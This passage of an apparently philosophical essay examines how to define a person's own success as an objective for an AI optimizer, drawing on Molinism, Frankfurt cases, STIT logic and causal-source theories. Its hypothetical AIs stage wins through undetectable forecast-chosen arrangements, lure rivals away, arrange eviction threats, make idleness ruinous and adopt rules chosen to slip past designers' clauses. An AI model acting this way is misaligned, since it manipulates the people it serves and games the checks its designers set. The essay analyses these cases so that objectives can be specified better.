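The AI finds an arrangement in which she wins and gets the organizers to use it. Even if its forecasts of a win and of a loss are each right only 80% of the time, she still has about an 80% chance of winning.

This is the hardest method to exclude. An inspector would find nothing wrong, because the AI hasn't weakened anyone and a random draw could have produced the same tournament.

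Philosophers of religion have long argued about a version of this case in which the forecaster is God. Molinists, named after the sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit Luis de Molina, believe that God has *middle knowledge*, which is knowledge of what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. Adams (1973), in *Middle Knowledge*, gives a biblical example: if David had stayed in the city of Keilah, Saul would have besieged it. David left, so Saul never had to decide. Molinists still hold that God knew what Saul would have done, and that Saul would have done it freely, with nothing determining his choice. Adams doubts that there are such truths, because he can't understand what it would be for them to be true. This is a serious problem for Molinism, but an AI only needs to know what a person would probably do.

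Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher who defends a similar view, distinguishes two ways in which God can bring something about. Morriston (2003), in *Does Plantinga's God Have Freedom-Canceling Control Over His Creatures?*, quotes his definitions. God *strongly actualizes* a state of affairs $S$ by causing it, along with every part of it that could have been otherwise. God *weakly actualizes* $S$ by strongly actualizing some state of affairs $S^*$ such that, if $S^*$ held, $S$ would hold too:

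$$\text{weak}(S) \iff \text{for some } S^*,\ \text{strong}(S^*) \text{ and } (S^* \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} S)$$

The arrow means "if the first were true, the second would be". Anything God strongly actualizes also counts as weakly actualized, but not the other way round. Plantinga thinks if God caused people to act well, they wouldn't be acting freely. So God can't strongly actualize a free action, but he can weakly actualize one by putting a person in a situation where he knows she would freely do it.

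Roughly, the AI strongly actualizes the seating plan and only weakly actualizes Ines's win. A designer might try to prevent staging by adding the condition "and the optimizer did not cause $X$". If "cause" means strong actualization, this condition stops the AI from altering the results but still lets it choose the seating plan based on a forecast.

### Is the forecaster a manipulator?

Critics say that a God who used middle knowledge in this way would be manipulating people, and that those people wouldn't be free. Bergmann (2024), in *Modest Molinism*, attributes the standard version of this objection to William Hasker and Nick Trakakis. *On Molinism and Manipulation* discusses several such arguments by analogy.

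In Richard Gale's version, which Morriston examines, pressing a button on a machine starts a random process that may release poison gas into a crowded stadium. If you press it by accident and the gas comes out, Gale thinks you didn't cause the deaths in the sense that matters for blame. But if you somehow knew that pressing it would release the gas, and pressed it anyway, he thinks you did cause them, even though the process is just as random. Gale concludes that God, who also knows what would happen, causes our actions in this sense and controls us much as a puppet master controls a puppet.

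Morriston accepts, for the sake of argument, that God would be accountable for what we do, but denies that this makes us any less accountable. If you tell Tom that Alice wants to go out with him, knowing how keen he is, you share responsibility for their date, but they are still mainly responsible for it. He also points out that a puppet master relies on causal laws, which leave the puppet no alternative, whereas God would rely on what people freely choose. This limits the results God could get. If Paul would give in to a temptation in some situation, God can bring about his lapse by putting him there, but can't make him freely resist there. The AI has the same limitation with Ines, since there is about one chance in a thousand that she loses in all ten arrangements.

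Dean Zimmerman extends the objection, arguing that Molinists must allow for a possible world in which God could get any possible person to do anything open to them by rearranging specks of dust from before the Big Bang. Bergmann replies that Molinists can deny that dust which never affects someone's mind makes any difference to her choices. But God could instead use things that do affect her mind, and so could an AI. Zimmerman's main claim is that nobody can be free while under another's complete control, but he admits he doesn't see how to prove it. Bergmann agrees with Thomas Flint that Zimmerman's stories shouldn't persuade anyone undecided. They also argue that if Bergmann freely does something in a certain situation, he could have refrained, and then what God knew about him would have been different.

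Climenhaga and Rubio defend the critics' conclusion differently. In *Molinism*, they argue that if the Molinist's claims were true, some set of facts would fully explain both Eve's sin and everything else she does that influences it, so she wouldn't be free. Their argument requires only that such facts exist, even if no one uses them. Morriston similarly argues against Gale that if facts outside our control settle what we do, we aren't free in the sense Gale and Plantinga are discussing, whether or not anyone is planning our lives.

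Mele raises the question for a world where earlier events determine every choice. In his example, a goddess called Diana designs an embryo so that the adult will one day perform a particular act.

I don't think the critics have shown that forecasting a person's actions takes away their freedom. But Ruth wanted her novel to be hers, not just to write it freely. Even if Morriston's reply is right, the forecaster could share responsibility for the novel.

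### Teachers, parents and game designers

But shared responsibility isn't enough to spoil a success, because almost everyone's achievements depend partly on other people. Tom's relationship with Alice doesn't belong to the friend who spoke to him. Teachers choose exercises that their pupils can probably do, parents sometimes let a child win at cards so that she keeps playing, and game designers make sure that players can beat the last level. In defending Molinism, Bergmann thinks that parents may sometimes exercise this kind of benevolent control over their children, even adult ones, though they can take it too far. He allows God more control because God created us and is too good to misuse it. Neither justification applies to an AI whose designers gave it an objective.

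Tripathi and Kapralos (2026), in *AI-Enabled Serious Games*, describe *scaffolding*, in which a teacher fits support to what the learner can currently do and withdraws it as she improves. They contrast this with games that adjust their difficulty mainly to keep people engaged, though both can use the same mechanism. One of their examples is a rule, of the kind used in early teaching programs, that presents material 20% more slowly if a pupil's accuracy falls below 70%. The slower pace may raise her marks, but if the program never speeds up again, she may not have learned much. Tripathi and Kapralos warn that systems trained by trial and error to maximize a score will improve whatever the score measures, which may not be learning.

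This suggests a test: take the arrangement away and see whether the person can still do it. Ines keeps what her coach taught her, but she loses the benefit of the lured-away rivals once they come back. The test gives the wrong answer elsewhere, however. The nurse could save the next choking man without any help, and her first rescue was still staged. A player who beats a well-designed last level may never be able to beat anything else, but she did beat that level. (She also knew that somebody had designed it to be beatable, which may matter.)

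Good intentions don't separate the two either, since the AI in these examples is trying to give Ines exactly what she asked for.

A better candidate is how closely the arranger fitted the arrangement to the result. In the dispute over earnings in *Free to Optimize*, an AI aims for someone to have at least $1 million, forecasts that she will earn $999,750, and gives her $250. Another AI gives her $1 million regardless of what she earns, so she ends up with $1,999,750. The second AI gives her far more, yet one side says it interferes less with her life, because every dollar she earns adds to the total. The first AI chose its gift by predicting her earnings and making up the difference.

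Human teachers rarely do anything like this, partly because they are bad at forecasting. A coach who could see which lessons would lead to a win on Saturday would be tempted to teach those. If she did, she would be doing what the AI does with the seating plan, even though her aims had not changed.

The authorship condition therefore has to depend on how the arranger chose, because nothing else separates the two versions of Truman's storm. It has to exclude plans that the AI picks because it foresees the win, but allow plans that make the person better at the task. Some plans fit both descriptions. Suppose fifty good coaches are available, and the AI sends Ines to the one with whom it foresees her winning. She becomes a better player and wins because of what she learned, but with most of the other forty-nine she would have learned just as much and lost.

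## Does it help to require that the person could have failed?

The most natural repair is to add a clause to the authorship condition: X counts only if it would not have happened without the person's effort. Philosophers call this *counterfactual dependence*, meaning that the outcome would have been different if the person had chosen or tried differently. The clause rules out Ines's win over the reversed chess program, because she would have won however she played. It also rules out the novel whose file the AI swaps at the end, because the text would have been the same whatever Ruth typed.

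The case of the lured-away rivals is harder. Ines would have lost if she had stayed at home, so in one sense her win depended on her. But if she had prepared less, and the AI had predicted this, it might have lured away a third rival. To decide whether her win depended on her preparation, we need to know whether to take the AI's possible response into account, and the clause doesn't specify this.

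### A million dollars

The million-dollar example in *Free to Optimize* shows how much this matters. One AI wants the earner, here called Maya, to have at least $1,000,000. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750 and gives her the remaining $250. The other AI gives her a flat $1,000,000, and she ends up with $1,999,750.

To find out how much depended on Maya, we compare what she has with what she would have had if she had done no work. An *act-level* comparison holds the AI's gift fixed. Without her work, she would have had $250 with the top-up or $1,000,000 with the flat gift, so her work made a difference of $999,750 in both cases.

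But the top-up was $250 only because the AI expected her to work. If she had been going to do nothing, it would have forecast that and given her the whole million. A *policy-level* comparison therefore holds fixed the AI's rule for choosing gifts, and lets the gift itself change. Let $e$ be what Maya earns and $\pi(e)$ the gift the AI chooses when it forecasts $e$. The two measures are:

$$D_{\text{act}} = \big(e + \pi(e)\big) - \big(0 + \pi(e)\big) = e$$

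$$D_{\text{policy}} = \big(e + \pi(e)\big) - \big(0 + \pi(0)\big) = e - \big(\pi(0) - \pi(e)\big)$$

So policy-level dependence equals her earnings minus the extra money she would have received if she had earned nothing. With the top-up, that extra is $1,000,000 − $250 = $999,750, which is exactly what she earned, so the dependence is zero. With the flat gift, the extra is zero, so the dependence equals her full earnings.

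| AI | Total if Maya works | Total if she idles, same gift | Total if she idles, same policy | Act-level dependence | Policy-level dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops her up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 | $0 |
| Gives $1,000,000 flat | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 | $999,750 |

This is why the larger gift interferes less on the policy-level reading. The top-up works like a benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar the recipient earns, while the flat gift works like a basic income.

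Maya's work is worth zero to her only up to the AI's target, since she would keep the extra if she could earn $1,200,000. The zero also assumes that the AI forecasts perfectly. Suppose it always notices when she is going to work but misses one in ten cases in which she is going to idle. If she idled, she would expect $0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.1 \times 250 = \$900{,}025$, so her work would be worth $99,975 to her, and less if the AI were better at forecasting.

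### Should it matter how the helper decides?

Yudkowsky writes the example as a dialogue. One speaker, whom we can call the bookkeeper, says that Maya made 99.975% of the money and the AI only 0.025%. His opponent says that if she had slacked off, the AI would have handed her the million, so her attempt to steer her own future was an illusion. The bookkeeper replies that the AI gave her $250 and left, so if she stops working now, $250 is all she will have.

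The opponent answers with Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. "Two-boxers" take both boxes because the million is either already there or not. "One-boxers" take only the closed box, because people who do so nearly always find the million. The opponent is a one-boxer and treats Maya's decision to idle as one that the AI would have predicted.

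The bookkeeper asks sarcastically whether an AI that hands over a flat million would therefore interfere less than one that hands over $250. After some thought, the opponent says yes. But the opponent also objects to an AI that hands over the same million because it wants Maya to end up with exactly $1,999,750, since that AI would have given her the full amount if she had been going to idle.

The bookkeeper finds this alarming. Maya receives the same gift, does the same work and ends up with the same money in both cases, yet the opponent approves of only one of the AIs. How can an AI help someone whose values depend on which algorithm it uses? And don't one-boxers usually say they care only about what works?

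The opponent's main reply is that people sometimes also care about how they reach a goal, and that a helper has to respect this even if it makes helping awkward. The opponent adds that algorithms produce decisions, and that an AI that wasn't trying to bring Maya up to a million would hardly have picked $250.

A commenter on the essay makes the clearer suggestion that what matters is what the AI would have done if the person had worked harder or less hard, rather than its algorithm as such. This answers much of the complaint. Two AIs with very different code count as the same if they would make the same gifts in the same cases, and $\pi$ records only those gifts. Maya also doesn't need to be a one-boxer. Newcomb's problem is about what to choose, and even a two-boxer can want a life in which nobody adjusts the result to cancel out her choices.

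The policy-level comparison also flags the seating plan that the AI picks by forecast, because Ines's preparation then adds little to her chance of winning. Suppose that with less preparation she would have a 0.4 chance of winning in each of the ten arrangements, instead of 0.5. If the organisers pick an arrangement at random, her preparation raises her chance by 0.1. If the AI picks by perfect forecast, her preparation raises it from $1 - 0.6^{10} \approx 0.994$ to $1 - 0.5^{10} \approx 0.999$, a gain of 0.005, or about a twentieth as much.

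An AI can still get around this requirement. Suppose the AI foresees that Maya will earn $999,750, wants her to have $1,999,750, and that morning adopts the rule "give Maya a million whatever she earns". If we hold the rule fixed, her work makes a difference of $999,750. But the AI chose this rule because of its forecast, and would have chosen a more generous one if it had foreseen that she would idle.

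*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes interventions by whether agents can adapt to them. In one example, a worker decides whether to go to university and an automated system decides whether to hire. Suppose someone forces the worker to go. In a *post-policy* intervention, this happens after the system's hiring rule is fixed. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the system has this information before it sets its rule and may set a different one. To detect the rule that the AI adopted for Maya that morning, the comparison has to be pre-policy for the AI but post-policy for her employer, who shouldn't learn in advance that she is going to idle. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to mixed cases, where only some agents can adapt.

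In theory, then, a version of the clause resists this trick, but evaluating it requires knowing what the AI would have decided, and how it would have chosen its own rules, in situations that never came up.

### Help that never arrives

Suppose an AI watches Ruth write her novel, ready to arrange for somebody within earshot to say the sentence she needs if she is about to give up. She never falters, so the AI does nothing. This is *standby help*. On the policy-level reading, her novel didn't depend on her, because the AI would have got her through anyway, even though every word came from her and nobody helped.

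Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, used a case like this against the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an action they couldn't have avoided. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal his involvement. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If he sees, perhaps from a twitch, that Jones will decide against the action, he will force the decision he wants with a threat, a potion or direct control of Jones's brain. But Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes.

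Although Jones couldn't have avoided the action, Frankfurt thinks it would be unreasonable to excuse him for it or to withhold the praise he would normally get. Everything would have happened the same way without Black, so Black's presence can't help to explain what Jones did. By the same reasoning, Ruth deserves full credit for her novel.

*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes the objection that Jones still has a "flicker of freedom", because he could have given the sign that would make Black intervene. The reply is that a sign such as a twitch is at most a precursor of a decision, and too slight to ground responsibility. In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the 'Principle of Alternate Possibilities'*, Alvarez argues that such cases don't make sense, because they need a mechanism that could cause someone to perform an action he cannot avoid, and nothing unavoidable would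 count as his action.

In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Levy reverses the case by considering a bystander who is ready to *enable* someone to act. For instance, a pianist with severe stage fright might be able to perform only because a friend in the wings would calm her if she panicked. Even if the friend never has to step in, he seems to affect what she is able to do. Levy sees no principled reason to count unused helpers like this one while ignoring Black, so we can't assume that Jones keeps the capacities that responsibility requires. *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* replies that Frankfurt's cases can be used against the principle in two ways, and that Levy's argument works against only one of them.

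The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives the best-known argument that an unused power matters. He imagines a kindly master who never interferes with her slave. The slave can still act only with her permission, so Pettit concludes that he isn't free. On this view, freedom requires that nobody has arbitrary power to interfere, whether or not they use it. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who define freedom as the absence of interference, answer that they can also explain why the slave is unfree, because they count the interference that would follow if he stopped behaving subserviently, even if it never happens.

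Pettit's requirement raises the question of how remote a possibility should count. Gerald Gaus has argued that the requirement leads to absurd conclusions because it implies that constraints people barely feel make them unfree. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* tries to answer him by clarifying how wide a range of possible worlds the requirement covers. But intervention by an AI on standby isn't a remote possibility. If Ruth had decided on a bad morning that she would rather be a gardener, the AI would have acted that same morning.

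Frankfurt and Pettit can both be right about Ruth, because Frankfurt asks whether the deed was hers and Pettit asks whether she was in charge of her life. Standby help that nobody uses takes nothing from her if she only wants to have written the novel, but it takes away some of what she wants if she also wants to steer her own life, as Yudkowsky's speaker does.

A designer could try to meet Frankfurt's objection by changing what has to depend on Ruth. Frankfurt himself says it is in a way up to Jones whether he acts on his own or because of Black. Likewise, if Ruth had faltered, she would not have finished *unaided*. But a clause requiring that "she finished unaided" depend on her needs a definition of "unaided", which is most of what the authorship condition was supposed to supply. The stricter clause, which requires that she could have failed to finish, may still be worth having as an incentive.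 It gives the wrong result when Ruth never falters, but an AI that scores 0 for standing by has no reason to stand by.

### Seeing to it that

Logicians have a precise way of expressing the idea that someone brought about X and that it might not have happened. It belongs to the logic of "seeing to it that", or STIT. At any moment many histories are still possible, and each agent's choice narrows them down to a smaller set. An agent *deliberatively sees to it that* X if her choice guarantees X and X was not already settled. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, write this as

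$$[i\ \text{dstit}]\,X \iff [i]\,X \wedge \neg\Box X.$$

Here $[i]X$ means that X is true in every history that $i$'s choice leaves open, and $\Box X$ means that X is true in every history still possible at that moment, whatever anyone chooses.

Requiring a guarantee makes the definition too strict for the authorship condition. Ines doesn't guarantee a win until she reaches a position from which she can force one, so by this definition most winners never see to it that they win. But the definition does let us prove something about optimizers.

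Suppose the AI and Ruth choose at the same moment, and their choices are independent, meaning that any choice open to one can go with any choice open to the other. Then the AI can't see to it that Ruth deliberatively sees to it that X:

1. Suppose the AI's choice does guarantee that Ruth deliberatively sees to it that X.
2. Take any possible history $h$, and look at the choice Ruth makes in it.
3. By independence, some history $h'$ combines that choice of Ruth's with the AI's actual choice.
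4. By step 1, Ruth sees to it that X in $h'$, so her choice there guarantees X.
5. She makes the same choice in $h$, so X is true in $h$ too.
6. Since $h$ could have been any possible history, X was already settled. But then Ruth didn't deliberatively see to it, which contradicts step 1.

Letting Ruth choose later doesn't remove the contradiction. *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) proves that one agent can't guarantee now that another will deliberatively see to something at the next moment. Whatever the first agent guarantees is already settled when the other chooses. The result depends on the requirement that X was not settled. In Ingmar Pörn's weaker logic, one agent can consistently bring it about that another brings something about. Lorini and Sartor think STIT is right to rule this out, because an outcome that would have happened anyway isn't the result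 of anyone's action.

This rules out guaranteeing another person's success, but someone can still stage it, and an optimizer can do very well without a guarantee. Lorini and Sartor give the example of two agents who choose in turn from an apple, a banana and a pear on a table. The second agent likes apples best, then bananas, then pears, so if the first eats the apple, the second will eat the banana. The second could still take the pear, which means the first agent's choice doesn't guarantee that somebody eats the banana. The second agent deliberatively sees to it that somebody does, even though the first could have planned this outcome.

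They therefore define influencing another agent to do something as seeing to it that every *rational* choice left to her leads her to do it. The influencer can add options, remove them, or change their payoffs, as rewards and punishments do. The stronger form of influence also requires that she might not have made that choice otherwise. Influence can pass along a chain, so the AI could influence a publisher to influence Ruth. At each step the person could have done something else, but doing so would have been irrational.

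The order in which agents act also affects who could have prevented an outcome. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, illustrates this with the case of Barry Beach, who was serving 100 years for murder in Montana when he applied for clemency in 2014. The governor could grant clemency only if a state board recommended it first. If the board recommends it and the governor refuses, the governor could have prevented Beach from staying in prison, but the board couldn't. If the governor acted first and the board second, these roles would switch.

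Shi calls an agent *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if it happens and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it, whatever the others did. In Ruth's case, an AI may finish her novel if she stops. If she finishes it herself, neither Ruth nor the AI is counterfactually responsible for its existence, because her stopping might not have prevented it and the AI couldn't have stopped her from writing.

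Shi also defines *responsibility for seeing to it*. An agent has this if she could guarantee the outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that removed the last chance of it not happening. Ruth qualifies if we assume she is able to finish, so Shi's two definitions give different results for her, much as Pettit's and Frankfurt's views do. But she qualifies only because the AI might have left the book unfinished. If the AI was certain to complete it, the novel was going to exist whatever Ruth chose.

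### Making idleness ruinous

Suppose a designer adopts policy-level dependence and rewards the AI for *more* of it instead of setting a minimum. The AI's score is the difference between how well off Maya is if she works and how well off she would be if she idled. The AI could raise the score by helping her earn more, but also by arranging for her to lose her $500,000 house if she ever stops working. That arrangement would raise the score from $999,750 to $1,499,750 without giving her anything. If she has a rich aunt who would support her through a bad year, the AI also has a reason to turn the aunt against her.

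Going back to a yes-or-no clause removes the reward for widening the gap, but the AI can still use threats. Suppose Ruth has a 0.3 chance of finishing her novel if left alone. The AI gets her landlord to agree to evict her unless she has a manuscript by spring, and her chance rises to 0.9. This case still satisfies every clause so far, because the novel is difficult to write and comes from her competence. If she gave up, there would be no novel, and the AI would let that happen.

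Whether the threat spoils her success seems to depend on what moved her to act. Frankfurt compares a man who acts purely out of terror at a threat with one who had already decided to do the same thing and acts on that decision. Both would have given in to the threat, but only the second is fully responsible for his action. It is hard to distinguish the two kinds of motive with a counterfactual test, because in either case there would have been no novel without her effort. This is a reason to ask what actually produced a success as well as what it depended on.

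A designer could forbid the AI to make idleness worse than it would have been without the AI. This would protect Maya's house and Ruth's flat, but the AI could still influence Ruth by changing her payoffs, offering her a prize so large that no sensible person would turn it down. Some prizes are surely fine, and a rule against all of them would also ban publishers' advances.

### Who has to fail?

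Dependence requires only that people *would* fail if they didn't try, or tried badly. Outside contests like tournaments, where most players have to fail, an AI could meet that condition without anyone failing. It would have to get everyone to try hard enough and give them tasks they could manage. But then it would be steering their efforts and choosing their tasks based on forecasts of how they would do. If it leaves people to decide these things themselves, some will try less than others or attempt more than they can do, and some of them will fail.

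With a good writing teacher, each of a thousand people in Ruth's position has a 0.5 chance of finishing, so about 500 never do. If the AI stages their successes, the chance is 0.99 and about 10 fail. An AI that respects the policy-level clause has to let about 490 more people fail, including some who needed only one well-timed remark.

The AI also can't just threaten to let people fail, because the clause depends on what the AI would really do. Yudkowsky considers a helper that pretends it won't step in and then does, and says this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank.

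The flat gift does suggest a way to make failure less harmful. Maya keeps her million whether or not she works, so idleness never ruins her, and every dollar she earns still makes a difference. An AI could guarantee a thousand would-be novelists a decent income and leave the novels entirely to them. Some may write less without the pressure, and those who fail still won't have written the books they wanted to. Such an arrangement doesn't help when the failure itself is the disaster, as when a patient doesn't recover.

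## Who is the source of a success that someone else planned?

If Ruth writes her novel to avoid eviction, and her AI arranged the threat, the novel depends on her effort and is also the AI's doing. Philosophers of free will study a purer version of this, in which someone plans another person's action decades ahead and then does not interfere again. They mostly ask whether the person acted freely. In answering, some also identify who or what produced the action, which an authorship condition requires.

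### Danny and Manny

*Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, by Tierney and Glick, retells cases from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In one, Danny's parents hoped to conceive a child one evening in 1986, and by luck they did. Thirty years later, Danny finds a wallet on an empty street with $500 and the owner's ID inside. He sees good reasons both to return it and not to, thinks for a while, and keeps the money. His universe is deterministic, meaning the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future.

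Manny lives exactly the same life, but the goddess Diana created him on purpose. She wants someone to keep that wallet on that day. She knows the state of the universe and its laws, so she works out which arrangement of atoms will grow into a man who does it, and she assembles that zygote.

The *manipulation argument* uses Manny to draw a conclusion about Danny:

1. Manny doesn't act freely, and he isn't morally responsible for keeping the money.
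2. Nothing that matters to freedom or responsibility separates Manny from Danny.
3. So Danny isn't free or responsible either, and nor is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

*Compatibilists*, who think people can be free in such a universe, have to reject one of the premises. A *hard-line* reply rejects premise 1 and accepts that Manny is responsible. De Marco and Cyr explain in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* that a *soft-line* reply rejects premise 2, usually by proposing a condition that ordinary people meet and manipulated people don't.

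The choice matters just as much when the planned action is good. Suppose Diana had designed Manny to write a novel. On the hard line, the novel is his, and an optimizer could plan Ruth's novel in the same way and it would still be hers. A successful soft-line reply would give a designer something to add to $A$.

### Finding the source

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) offer a soft-line reply based on *interventionism*, the view that one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second. Adina Roskies had used the same approach in 2012 to give an account of self-authorship, drawing on John Campbell's work on how mental states control behaviour.

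An outcome usually has many causes. Deery and Nahmias rank them by the strength of their links to the outcome. One cause has a stronger link than another if it does better on two conditions, which Tierney and Glick named:

1. *Reliability*: with the background held fixed, more of the different settings of the cause allow us to predict the outcome.
2. *Stability*: the link continues to predict the outcome under a wider range of changes to the background.

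The *causal source* of an outcome is the cause with the strongest link to it. Deery and Nahmias add that people are fully free and responsible only if the causal source of their actions lies in their own psychology, specifically in the capacities that compatibilists think free action requires.

Danny's decision is a cause of the theft, because changing it to "return the wallet" would prevent the theft. The link is fairly stable, since he would carry out his decision in rain or snow, and whether the wallet was black or brown, though perhaps not if a police officer appeared. His decision is the source because nothing in the distant past has as stable a link to the theft. A slightly different past would probably have led to a different outcome.

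Manny's decision is linked to his theft in exactly the same way, but Diana's plan is another candidate for the theft's source. If she had wanted him to return the wallet, she would have built a different zygote, and she would have foreseen any difference in the background and adjusted her design.

Deery and Nahmias illustrate this with an example that *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells. Just after Manny decides to keep the money, his sister texts him that she has landed on Mars. He is so proud that he forgets the wallet and walks off. Manny couldn't have allowed for a message he didn't know was coming, but Diana would have foreseen it thirty years earlier and planned around it. Her link to the theft is therefore more stable than his, so she is its source.

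On a strict reading, Diana meets only one of the conditions better than Manny does. Deery and Nahmias accept that the two are equally reliable causes of the theft, and they rely on stability to distinguish them.

### Adding the source to the objective

A designer could now require that no link from the optimizer to $X$ be firmer than the person's own:

$$A(p, X, h) \iff \text{the first draft holds in } h, \text{ and } s_o \le s_p$$

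Here $s_p$ measures how firmly $X$ follows from the person's decision to try for it, and $s_o$ measures how firmly $X$ follows from the optimizer's decision to aim for it. $X$ passes if the two are equal, because Deery and Nahmias allow two equally firm causes to share responsibility. To assign numbers, we can use the measure of stability in Usher's *Agency, Teleological Control and Robust Causation* (2018), which is the fraction of nearby possible worlds in which the effect comes about.

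The AI that forecasts Ines's results under ten seating plans picks one in which she wins the club championship. With that plan fixed, she would win in about half of the nearby worlds, because an opponent might have slept better or caught a cold, so $s_p$ is 0.5. But where that plan would lose, the AI would have foreseen it and nearly always found another plan in which she wins, so $s_o$ is about 0.999 and her win doesn't count. If the AI picks a seating plan at random, both figures are 0.5 and a win counts.

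The clause also covers the case of the fifty good coaches. If the AI foresees which coach Ines would win with and sends her to that one, its link to her win is stronger than hers, because it would have chosen a different coach if that one were going to fail her. If it just picks a good coach, the figure is 0.6 for both of them, and she gets the credit for what she learned.

The case of a helper who stands by and ends up doing nothing is less clear. Deery and Nahmias say that such a helper isn't a cause of the result, and so can't be its source. De Marco and Cyr reply that the helper's earlier decision to ensure the result might still be a cause.

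### The boss, the assassin and the pothole

Tierney and Glick's main objection is that reliability and stability can favour different causes. For example, a mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and she poisons the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. Her decision is the more reliable cause because she could have chosen many other methods and times, while the boss could choose only whether to hire someone and whom to hire. The boss's decision is the more stable cause because a hired killer will probably go out even if it rains or her favourite film is on television, whereas someone who kills for fun might stay at home. The boss can also hire another assassin if the first one fails.

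So neither has the strongest link on both conditions. Tierney and Glick go through the ways of resolving this, and reject them all:

- **There is no source.** Then neither the boss nor the assassin is responsible, although either would have been if they had acted alone.
- **There are two sources**, because being strongest on one condition is enough. This fits the murder well. But Manny ties with Diana on reliability, so he becomes a source too, and nothing separates him from Danny any more.
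- **Reliability decides.** Then only the assassin is responsible, merely because she had more ways to do it.
- **Stability decides.** Then only the boss is responsible, which may sound tolerable until we apply the rule to traffic.

Suppose a driver who isn't paying attention hits a pothole and crashes. The crash wouldn't have happened without the pothole, or if the driver had been paying attention. But the pothole might have caused a crash under a wider range of conditions than the driver's inattention would have. If so, the pothole is the source of the crash, and the driver isn't responsible. The same problem arises when the other cause is a person. A careful truck driver nearby might have the most stable link to the crash because of her truck's momentum, even though she did nothing wrong. Tierney and Glick conclude that we can use stability to decide where to intervene to prevent crashes,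 which is a different question from who is to blame.

Deery and Nahmias could also say that sourcehood comes in degrees, and that the boss is more of a source than the assassin. But Manny's link to his theft is as strong as Danny's, so Manny and Danny are sources to the same degree. Diana is more of a source than Manny, but that doesn't lower his degree of sourcehood. It would only if the degrees had to add up to 1, and Tierney and Glick see no reason to think they must, since several people can each be fully responsible for something they did together.

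If shares of credit had to add up to one, an optimizer maximizing a person's expected credit could do better by withholding help. Suppose Ines has a 0.5 chance of winning without help. She would get all the credit for a win, so the expected score is 0.5. If the AI finds her a coach, her chance rises to 0.6, but she and the AI are then equally firmly linked to the win. She gets half the credit and the expected score falls to 0.3, so the AI would refuse to find her a coach.

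The authorship clause avoids some of these objections because it compares the person only with the optimizer, so potholes, mountains and publishers don't matter. But the boss and the assassin are a serious problem for it. An AI that makes sure Ruth finishes her novel is like the boss, since it settles only that there will be a novel, and her choices determine which of countless possible books she writes. If the novel stops counting as hers only when the AI outdoes her on both conditions, the AI can secure the novel as firmly as it likes. If stability alone decides, she loses the credit for a book in which every sentence is her own. It may be most accurate to say that the AI is the source of there being a novel and Ruth is the source of what it says, although she wanted to be the source of both.

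### What belongs to the person?

Tierney and Glick also consider the reply that the assassin's psychology includes the fact that someone has hired her. Her decision would then be as stable a cause as the boss's and a more reliable one, so he would escape responsibility altogether. A different model might give a better answer, but they object that we can't use a model to determine who is responsible if we need a theory of responsibility to decide what goes into it.

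The same difficulty affects Ines. When we measure how firmly her win follows from her own effort, we can either count what the AI has done for her or ignore it:

| The AI's plan | AI's link | Ines's link, counting what the AI did | Ines's link, ignoring what the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a seating plan by forecast | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lures her two strongest rivals away | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.5 |
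| Sends her to a good coach | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Luring the rivals away passes if we count the AI's contribution, but coaching fails if we ignore it. Getting both cases right requires counting the lessons, because Ines has made them part of her own skill, and ignoring her rivals' absence. That seems reasonable, but it relies on a judgment about what belongs to Ines, which isn't part of the definition of a causal source. This approach also lets the AI change Ines herself, since anything it puts into her mind counts as hers.

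### The earliest source

Usher handles that problem better by looking for the earliest firm cause, not the firmest. In his account, a cause is firm if it would have produced the effect even in somewhat different circumstances. We trace the effect back through its firm causes and stop where the slightest change would have sent events another way. An agent is responsible for the effect if she is the earliest firm cause and her action served her long-term interests. Most people are the earliest firm cause of what they do, because their character came from innumerable small influences, none of which would have reliably produced it.

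If another agent controls the person's goals, her success traces back through her to that agent. Her responsibility then depends on the difference between the control she used and the control the other agent had over her.

The girl wanted to play the violin until an AI steered her towards running. Suppose its films and encouragement would have won her over in 70% of nearby worlds, and that once she wants to win the regional 5,000 metres, she does so in 80%. The AI's link to her win is then $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$. Her own link is stronger, at 0.8, so the win counts as hers under the clause $s_o \le s_p$. Usher's method detects the AI's control over her goal, and if we simply subtract that 0.7 from her 0.8, she is left with 0.1.

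Parents and teachers shape what children want too. Usher says that good education differs from indoctrination by degree, in that it leaves people with varied values and ways of thinking instead of making them alike. For a single pupil, we could ask how many different things she might have ended up wanting.

Usher, however, takes a hard line on Manny. Diana based her design on the actual state of the universe. If we now make it rain on the day of the theft, she can't do anything about it, so Usher thinks her link to the theft isn't stable at all. Tierney and Glick reply that we should imagine a world in which it was always going to rain, and that Diana would have designed Manny differently there.

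This is the choice between act-level and policy-level comparisons that arose with Maya's million dollars. Usher holds Diana's act fixed, while Tierney and Glick hold her goal fixed. If a designer follows Usher, the AI can choose Ines's seating plan by forecast, because a cold could still ruin the plan after the organizers have posted it. So the designer needs Tierney and Glick's reading.

### Does anyone have Diana's powers?

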